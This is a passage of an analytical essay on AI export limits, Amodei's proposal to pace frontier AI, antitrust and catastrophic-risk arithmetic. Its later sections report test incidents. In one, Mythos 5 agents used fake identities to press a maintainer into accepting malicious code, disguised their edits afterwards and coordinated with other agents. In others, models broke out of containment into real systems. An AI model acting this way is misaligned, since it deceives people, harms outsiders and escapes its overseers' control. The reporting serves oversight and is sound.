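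India prepared for a cutoff anyway. By July 6 its IT ministry was building its own capability to test critical software instead of waiting for Mythos (Gupta, 2026, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*). *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (Business Today, 2026) describes support for domestic developers such as Sarvam AI. Others proposed an annual fund of 500 billion rupees, about $5 billion, and greater use of open-source and Chinese models (The Next Web, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). Each year the fund would spend more than four times the entire budget of India's national AI programme, so it may never exist on that scale. Testing software is a more realistic goal for India than training a competitor to Mythos.

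Ng expected more investment of this kind. He compared it to China's chip industry, which he said had progressed slowly until the United States restricted its supplies. If he is right, cutting off foreign customers could eventually shrink American developers' lead.

### How well the ladder argument fits

Britain banned the export of spinning machines, but its own mills could keep using them. The June directive took Anthropic's best products off the market at home as well as abroad, and gave its customers a reason to try other suppliers. Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that all the major frontier labs employ many foreigners. He argued that if Washington applied the same rule to every lab, developing frontier models would become unprofitable and perhaps illegal. A government that wanted to protect its leading AI companies would be unlikely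 to choose such a rule.

A ladder critic could answer that the argument is about countries, and that a government can hurt one of its own companies while holding foreigners back. This happened for a few days after June 26, when approved American organizations had Mythos 5 again and most foreign ones did not. But the historical condition is still not met, because Anthropic and OpenAI did not rise by renting a stronger model from abroad. The limit on AI research comes closer to meeting it, since Anthropic now uses its own models to help build their successors.

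The ladder argument is stronger for cyber defence, because countries outside the US could not obtain even defensive tools on equal terms. They still got some of the benefit. When Microsoft repairs a flaw that Mythos found in Windows, a hospital in Lyon gets the repair too. But Microsoft won't check the software that a French health insurer or an Indian bank wrote for itself.

Attackers will eventually get similar tools, so organizations that wait longer for access have less time to fix their flaws first. On June 2 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. If attackers get one in January 2027, an organization that received Mythos in April 2026 will have had nine months to find and fix its flaws, one admitted in July six months, and one admitted in October three.

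The risk from Chinese and Russian military intelligence, which Lutnick cited as the legal ground, does not justify shutting out the insurer or the bank. Washington could have let Anthropic vet foreign defenders as it vets American ones and still refused access to anyone the government suspected of working for a hostile intelligence service.

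## A slowdown agreed by the leaders

The leaders can gain from an agreed slowdown, depending on what they agree to limit. Such an agreement therefore may not answer the two critiques, even though a company that wanted to hold its competitors back would hardly volunteer to slow down itself.

### Speed caps, ceilings and chip limits

Suppose an index of AI capability rises by 14 points a year. The leader's best model scores 174 and the follower's scores 166, so the follower needs about seven months to reach the leader's current score. The table compares their scores a year later under different limits. It assumes that a chip shortage would cut the follower's progress to 10 points a year.

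| Limit | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 188 | 180 | 8 | 7 months |
| Both slow to 7 points a year | 181 | 173 | 8 | 14 months |
| Ceiling at 180 for both | 180 | 180 | 0 | None |
| Chip limits on the follower only | 188 | 176 | 12 | 14 months |
| Only the leader slows to 7 points a year | 181 | 180 | 1 | 1 month |
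| The leader slows to 7 points a year and the follower faces chip limits | 181 | 176 | 5 | 6 months |

A speed cap on both the leader and the follower leaves the gap at 8 points but doubles the time the follower needs to close it. The leader has the best product for longer and can spend less on improving it. Under a ceiling of 180, the leader reaches the limit in about five months and then has to wait while the follower catches up. Chip limits on the follower widen the gap to 12 points after one year and 20 after three. The arithmetic is the same whether the two are the United States and China or Anthropic and a start-up.

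The example leaves out several complications. A follower that relies on distillation would slow down when the leader did, because it would have no better model to learn from. A leader waiting under a ceiling could keep buying chips and doing research, then jump ahead as soon as the ceiling rose. Two models with equal scores may also differ in how dangerous they are.

The assumption of steady progress matters most. If AI systems speed up AI research, progress might double to 28 points a year, and a follower still seven months behind would then trail by 16 points. A speed cap that held the gap at 8 points would leave the follower better off.

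### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the most detailed proposal for a slowdown by the head of a leading lab. He wrote that he had been convinced by AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend). He compared slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

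He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.
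2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

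According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei also urged Washington to continue restricting China's supply of computing power by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of the country, and by acting against smugglers and Chinese developers' use of data centres abroad. Yet he acknowledged that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reported.

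The example shows why he wanted both the slowdown and the chip limits. If American companies slowed to half speed and China did not, China would catch up in about 14 months. With chip limits that cut China's progress to 10 points a year, it would take 32 months. To preserve the American lead indefinitely, the chip limits would have to halve China's speed. The chip limits therefore make an American slowdown acceptable to someone who fears a Chinese lead.

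Amodei wrote openly that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Critics can fairly quote this as evidence of the effect he wanted. It is weaker evidence that his motive was to protect Anthropic, because someone who sincerely feared an authoritarian country taking the lead would also want a slowdown that kept the United States ahead.

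### Support and opposition at home

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. OpenAI had already asked in July for a national framework for evaluating new models. Altman and Musk's support would be surprising if a speed cap only preserved Anthropic's lead over their companies. But favourable comments don't commit either company to anything, and all three companies are well ahead of most others, so they might all gain from a cap that kept them there.

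President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development. He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Leavy's worry would be justified if American companies slowed down and nothing held China back. The Chinese government worried instead that China would face chip limits whether or not American companies slowed down. Each complaint is about a different half of Amodei's plan, and a government could carry out either half without the other.

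### The reply from Beijing

On September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The commerce ministry was blunter, calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan observed that the commerce ministry had treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. But the US government already had chip controls of the kind Amodei wanted to keep.

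An editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The newspaper also quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, called Amodei's position contradictory because he wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, of the Shenzhen Institute, said that once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

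Xiao's point about competition is true and is a reason to examine Anthropic's proposals carefully, but it applies equally to the Chinese companies that would gain from an end to chip limits. Liu's point is more interesting because it doesn't depend on Amodei's motive. A government that regards Anthropic as strategic infrastructure will be slow to break it up or let it fail, even if the company never asked for protection.

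Rival governments often cooperate on one danger while competing over everything else, so Xiang is wrong to call the position a contradiction. But he has identified a bargaining problem, because when Amodei proposed in September to continue the chip limits, he was asking China to accept a slower pace while remaining short of chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked ABC News what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the most advanced computing power.

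The case for the limits depends on how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities count, how large a lead would have to be and how long it would have to last. He also asks how a slight advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to make those things unimportant, the United States might not be able to control it either.

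These are good questions, but a government may not be able to answer them before it has to decide. Even a modest chance of serious military harm could be reason enough to keep some chips from a rival's armed forces. But the government would need a much better answer to Bauschard to justify a policy meant to slow China's whole AI industry for three to five years.

### Why an agreement to slow down resembles a cartel

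Amodei's second step could conflict with American antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. An agreement to develop products more slowly can restrict trade as effectively as an agreement on prices.

Suppose two competing labs each have annual revenue of $5 billion and spend $4 billion a year on new models. If one halves its spending alone, it saves $2 billion but may lose more than that in revenue as customers leave for the better model. If both halve their spending, each keeps its customers and earns an extra $2 billion, while the customers get slower improvement. The labs save just as much if the danger they cite is imaginary, so a court can't treat their enthusiasm for the agreement as evidence that the danger is real.

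The suspicion has precedents. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 1978 an engineering society argued before the Supreme Court that without its ban on competitive bidding, price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

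The members of a cartel also need to catch anyone who cheats. Embedded evaluators could catch cheating on an agreement to slow down, since they would see whether a company was training a larger model than it had promised. An honest safety agreement needs the same checks, so the risk of collusion is a reason to have evaluators report to a public authority as well as to the companies, rather than to keep them out.

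AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already questioned in September whether companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

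The companies' wish for both regulation and an exemption doesn't prove that the request is a ruse. A company that believed a slowdown was urgent might ask for a law and, in case Congress was slow to pass one, for permission to coordinate in the meantime. But whatever the motive, the objection to the exemption's effect is sound, because a broad exemption would let the largest developers decide together how quickly they compete, without involving customers or smaller rivals.

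### What the Banks-Schiff bill would exempt

In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill is much narrower than the companies' request, though people sometimes discuss the two together. It would let companies share threat information and help one another against risks such as foreign theft, distillation or weaponization of American models, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolization would stay illegal, and the companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action.

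The exemption would work as a defence in court. PolicyRisk explains that a company facing an antitrust suit would have to prove that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and only for security. The attorney general could still ask a judge to stop the conduct. Representative Bob Latta filed a related House amendment in June that defines "exclusively" as allowing no more than an insubstantial part of the use to serve another purpose (House Rules Committee, 2026).

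Suppose OpenAI finds that a group of resellers is collecting its models' answers for a Chinese lab. Under the Banks-Schiff bill, OpenAI could warn Anthropic about the accounts and help block them, but the two companies could not agree to postpone their next models until spring. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) describes the bill's antitrust exemption as covering threat information and coordinated "defensive measures", and a promise to train more slowly is hard to fit into either category. Objections to an antitrust exemption for a slowdown therefore don't apply to this bill.

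One weakness of the bill is that the government would withhold the companies' notices from the public, so a start-up that lost access to a model might never learn which coordinated measure was responsible. The ladder critic's more basic complaint is that Banks defended the bill by saying it would protect "America's technological edge", which is about staying ahead, not safety. The part of the bill on stolen models can be justified without that reason, as can a ban on fraudulent accounts.

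Defenders say that current antitrust law discourages useful cooperation. Just Security reported that the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems, and that the problem may be worse for small start-ups, which can afford less legal review. If so, a clear rule about sharing information about threats could help the small companies that the moat critique is meant to protect. Senators also sought to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

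In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers on whether an agreement to slow down needs special protection. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common answer was that advice from the antitrust agencies would be enough. A company can already describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether officials would challenge it. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought even official advice should avoid weighing safety against lost competition, partly because of the engineers' case.

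A third expert preferred that the government regulate AI directly. This would largely avoid the cartel problem, since companies that obey a public speed limit needn't agree on one privately. The limit could still favour the leaders, as the example shows, but legislators would have to defend it in public and could vary it for smaller developers.

### Who would check the companies

Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that Amodei trusts the AI industry to regulate itself, in ways that all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise when they become inconvenient. He notes that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

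Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more specific. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. He cites Anthropic advertisements that offer entry-level employees around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as an equally skilled employee at the next desk will eventually apply for that employee's job. If Anthropic's funders pay evaluators the higher salary, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to judge. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

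This is a serious objection to evaluators whom a company invites and can dismiss, but it is weaker against the version Amodei wanted governments to require. A law could fund evaluators through a levy on all frontier companies and bar them from working for any of those companies for two years afterwards. These remedies would not increase the number of qualified people, though, and the levy would need to exempt small developers.

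The White House accord of September is self-regulation with official encouragement, since no law made the six companies sign and they choose their own auditors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic had begun working with some. Karpf's objection to voluntary evaluators applies equally to auditors the companies hire themselves.

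In this second essay, on November 30, Amodei asked for much more legislation. He proposed a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set rules for pacing the frontier and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports that passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

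These positions are hard to reconcile with the claim that Amodei simply wants the industry to police itself. Anthropic would still face lawsuits and stricter state laws, both of which the largest companies have good reason to fear. Karpf's charge that the proposals suit Anthropic is easier to defend. Anthropic already does much of what the law would require, and a speed limit on every frontier developer would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. That effect would depend on details Amodei has not settled, such as whether a developer that was behind could move faster until it caught up.

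### Anthropic's delay

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Amodei said the company needed time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the announcement the same day.

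Anthropic continued some of its work and kept selling its existing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to safety projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve later ones. For a lab that produced a new model every 90 days, adding the full wait to each cycle would slow its progress by about 13%.

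Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the example above, a leader that made no progress for six weeks would lose about 1.6 points of its 8-point lead. Anthropic accepted that setback without any guarantee that its competitors would do the same. A company that wanted only to preserve its lead would have waited for a binding agreement.

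Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was taking several other steps that required sacrifices, and that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. If OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had lost time too, the delay reduced Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks.

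Outsiders can't tell which commenter is right, because only the company knows what training it had planned for November. An embedded evaluator could compare the October plans with how the company actually used its computers. This is a practical argument for Amodei's first step, provided that evaluators can publish what they find.

### What the plan offers China

Trump hosted Xi for a state visit in September. In a footnote to his second essay, Amodei praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline can stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds.

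The Commerce Department's new licence requirement for computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad resembles one of the measures Amodei had requested. In his second essay he also backed three bills on chip controls, according to Mowshowitz, and repeated that the United States should coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". By early December the United States had tightened the limits on China's computing power, while the slowdown in America consisted of voluntary delays. In this respect the ladder critique fits what has happened better than what Amodei proposed.

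The combination could look different if China joined a speed cap. Suppose both countries agreed to a maximum of 7 points a year and could verify compliance. Chip limits that held China to 10 points a year would then not help preserve the American lead, because the cap would already hold China to 7. Washington could offer to relax the limits in return for China's agreement, and the gap would stay at 8 points. That would answer Lee's question, although the United States might want to keep some limits in case China broke the agreement.

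China might still refuse a cap that left it permanently behind. Japan accepted such an agreement in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States had. An unlimited race against richer countries would probably have left Japan further behind. But the ratio caused lasting resentment there, and in 1934 the government announced that it would leave the treaty. A ceiling would be easier for China to accept because it would let China catch up, but for that reason Amodei would be unlikely to support one. The two governments might compromise on a speed cap that allowed the country behind to move somewhat faster. If China moved at 9 points a year and the United States at 7, China would draw level in four years, which is within the period when Amodei thinks a lead matters most.

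## Why catastrophic risk is a different reason for limits

A government that wants to protect its own AI companies and a government that fears an engineered pandemic may end up restricting the same foreign developer. But the second government would still have its reason if it had no AI industry to protect. Its case rests on four premises:

1. Some advanced AI models have a real chance of causing enormous harm.
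2. Most of that harm would fall on people who took no part in the decision to build or release the model, and nobody could fully compensate them.
3. A developer or government that bears only part of the harm will sometimes go ahead when the expected loss to everyone exceeds the benefit to everyone.
4. People may use rules to stop others from imposing a large risk on them without their consent, if milder measures would not work.

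If all four premises are true, a government may limit such models whoever builds them, because none of the premises depends on who is ahead. Most of the dispute is about the first, which is a question of evidence. The second and third describe an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Simple arithmetic shows how it works.

### What a company leaves out

Let b be what a developer gains by releasing a model now instead of after six more months of safety work. Let p be the extra chance of disaster from releasing now, L the total loss from a disaster, and s the share of that loss the developer bears. A developer that considers only its own interests releases now if b is greater than p × s × L. Society should weigh p × L against the benefit to everyone, including customers.

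Suppose the company is worth $500 billion and would gain $2 billion from the early release, while its customers would gain $3 billion. The release adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion and bankrupt the company. The company's own expected loss is $0.5 billion, so it goes ahead. The world's expected loss is $10 billion, twice the total benefit of $5 billion. If the added chance of disaster were below 0.05%, the release would be good for both the company and the world, and if it were above 0.4%, the company would choose to wait. Between those figures, the company gains from a release whose expected cost to the world exceeds its benefit.

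Courts usually reduce this conflict by making companies pay for the damage they do, which raises s. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If the disaster cost $20 trillion instead of $10 trillion, s would fall from 5% to 2.5% and the company's calculation would stay the same. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It weakens Dickinson's case for relying on general liability law, which handles a leaked customer database much better than a pandemic.

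A limit isn't always justified. If customers would gain $20 billion from the early release, the benefit would exceed the expected loss and the company should go ahead. The people who run AI companies would also suffer in a pandemic, so they have a reason to be careful beyond protecting their company's share value. But the danger to them is still much smaller than the danger to everybody else combined.

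### What a state leaves out

Governments face the same temptation. Suppose a country with 4% of the world economy could gain $20 billion by letting its national lab skip a round of safety tests. Skipping them adds a 0.5% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, with each country's losses proportional to its economy. The country's expected loss is $2 billion, so it skips the tests, although the world's expected loss is $50 billion. A country with a quarter of the world economy, roughly the American share, would expect to lose $12.5 billion and skip them too.

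The Chinese foreign ministry's demand for "equal rights to develop and use AI" is therefore strong for some risks and weak for others. A country may risk its own money. If South Korea's steel programme had failed, Koreans would have paid for it. List's tariffs would have cost British exporters some sales, but no exporter has a right to foreign customers. But a model that could start a pandemic endangers people in countries that gain nothing from it and had no say in its development.

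International law makes a similar distinction. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The smelter was an ordinary business on Canadian soil, but that did not entitle it to injure people across the border. A single sentence of the 1992 Rio Declaration affirms both each state's right to exploit its own resources and its responsibility not to damage other countries' environments.

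The smelter had already caused damage, though, and the arbitrators asked for clear and convincing evidence of serious injury. A government that limits AI to prevent a catastrophe has to rely on a forecast, because the harm hasn't happened yet.

### Why irreversibility matters

A legislature can repeal a mistaken tariff. By contrast, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classes five as almost impossible to reverse, including training a catastrophically dangerous model and releasing one. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can then run the model. Developers also make many copies of the weights during training, and even a developer that deleted every copy could not prove to another country's government that it had.

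Irreversibility can change whether a developer should release a model before testing is finished. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $10 billion a year for five years, but has a 10% chance of also doing $60 billion of damage a year. Testers need one year to find out whether it is dangerous. If the developer can withdraw the model, releasing it now has an expected value of $40 billion, against $36 billion for waiting until the tests are done. If the developer can't withdraw it, the expected value of releasing it now falls to $20 billion, so waiting is better.

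Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. But this uncertainty could justify almost any restriction. Restrictions can also have lasting effects, since a country kept out of an industry for ten years may never catch up.

Some of Barnett's proposals would alarm any ladder critic. He wants governments to keep chip production concentrated, to let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to accept inspection, and to steer small buyers toward renting computing power instead of owning chips. An official in Jakarta might see little difference between this and Britain's ban on exporting spinning machines. But Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt frontier development, and he would eventually prohibit large training runs in the United States as well. The hardware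 restrictions would still apply to latecomers immediately, while the prohibition would come later, if at all.

### The least careful developer

A tariff on cloth protects German mills whatever France does, but the protection a safety rule gives depends on what others do, because one careless developer can cause a disaster that harms everyone. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) opens with a remark by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology".

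Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year and the tenth has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5.9%. Eliminating the risk from the nine careful developers would reduce it only to 5%, while bringing the careless one up to their current standard would reduce it to about 1%.

The risk that a careless developer could cause a catastrophe gives a government a reason to cover latecomers that has nothing to do with their sales. This argument is also convenient for a leader that wants to supervise its competitors. But the careless developer may not be a latecomer, so a rule based on this reasoning has to apply as strictly to a reckless company in San Francisco as to one in Hangzhou.

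### A reason that applies to the leader first

Protection usually leaves the protected company free to do what it was already doing, but a limit based on danger affects the leader first if the leader's models are the most dangerous. OpenAI gave its Astra model safeguards that its weaker models didn't have. When the company tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited hacking help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI probably lost some legitimate computer security customers because of those refusals.

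This difference from protectionism exists only when danger triggers the rule. Chip export controls don't restrict American developers at all, so their supporters can't defend them by saying that the rules restrict the leader first. Even when danger does trigger a rule, a latecomer may reach the threshold just after the leader has learned how to comply and earned the money to do so.

Critics also have a good reply to the premise about consent. OpenAI and Anthropic did not ask people in Kenya or Indonesia before training their strongest models, so if it is wrong to impose a catastrophic risk on people without their consent, these companies are already doing wrong. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, call mass deaths in the Global South "particularly unjust" when the technology that caused them mainly benefits the North.

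The reply means that a government can't consistently cite consent to restrict foreign labs and ignore it when its own labs train something more dangerous. It doesn't give latecomers a right to impose the same risk, though, because a second dangerous lab makes the people in Kenya less safe.

### What government testers found

The moat critique holds that AI companies exaggerate the danger, so it matters who produced the evidence. AISI is a government body and does not sell AI models.

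In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent (a model working by itself over many steps) had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

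In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

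AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The institute acknowledged that it had contributed to the problem by allowing internet access, switching off the developers' filters and never telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. A faulty prompt led some agents to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents with correct instructions sometimes misbehaved too.

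At first AISI could not tell whether the agents knew that their targets were real. In October it published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which it replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. Telling the model this did not lower the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name suits an agent that does what someone asked in a way that person never wanted, and such an agent can be dangerous without any ill will.

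AI models have also become better at attacking networks. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December 1, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted any way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

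Thesis9 also points out that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company would probably be harder to attack. But even AISI did not expect such a large jump since April, as Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security evaluator Irregular, describes a less dramatic advance. On tests involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

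### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit evaluator that Amodei suggested embedding in AI companies, falls between the government testers and the companies. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

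This is only modestly reassuring, since a model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

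METR is not fully independent. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it removed nothing. From a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Withholding this evidence might be good for safety, and it certainly protects Anthropic from competitors. Readers can't tell which of these reasons led Anthropic to make each redaction.

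SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, which were less comforting than Anthropic's own.

### What the companies reported about themselves

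In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which the first search had missed. In each case an outside testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

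Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company also raised its rating of a category of smaller hazards, including models that tamper with an organization's systems, from "very low" to "low".

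OpenAI disclosed a security incident on July 21, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Hugging Face had to defend itself against the break-in to its systems, so OpenAI's account is not the only evidence of it. Outsiders know much less about the containment failure behind OpenAI's September pause. In November the company said it now trained such models without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

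These disclosures do not fit the charge of exaggeration well. A company can advertise a powerful model without telling customers that it failed to contain one, an admission that might also expose it to legal claims. Anthropic was also more reassuring about the risk of catastrophe than its reviewers were. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" in its headings, while METR doubted that the company's methods could support such confidence.

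A cynic could answer that Anthropic profits by calling its current models safe and future models, including its competitors', dangerous. Anthropic's statements alone can't settle that, so the outside tests matter more. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level, at which a model can attack many well-defended systems without human help. AISI's December results don't show whether it had, because they cover one simulated network with no defenders, not many real systems. But Astra did break into a well-protected network without human help, so OpenAI's warning is hard to dismiss as advertising.

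### The sceptics' best case

Informed sceptics can accept all of these test results. Their best argument is that nobody has shown how an AI model would get from breaking into a computer to killing millions of people. The July agents failed to get past one alert maintainer, and the criminals in the NCSC's November report were exploiting familiar weaknesses. No test measures the chance of a catastrophe, and METR's reviewers thought that chance was low even after seeing an unpublished version of Anthropic's evidence.

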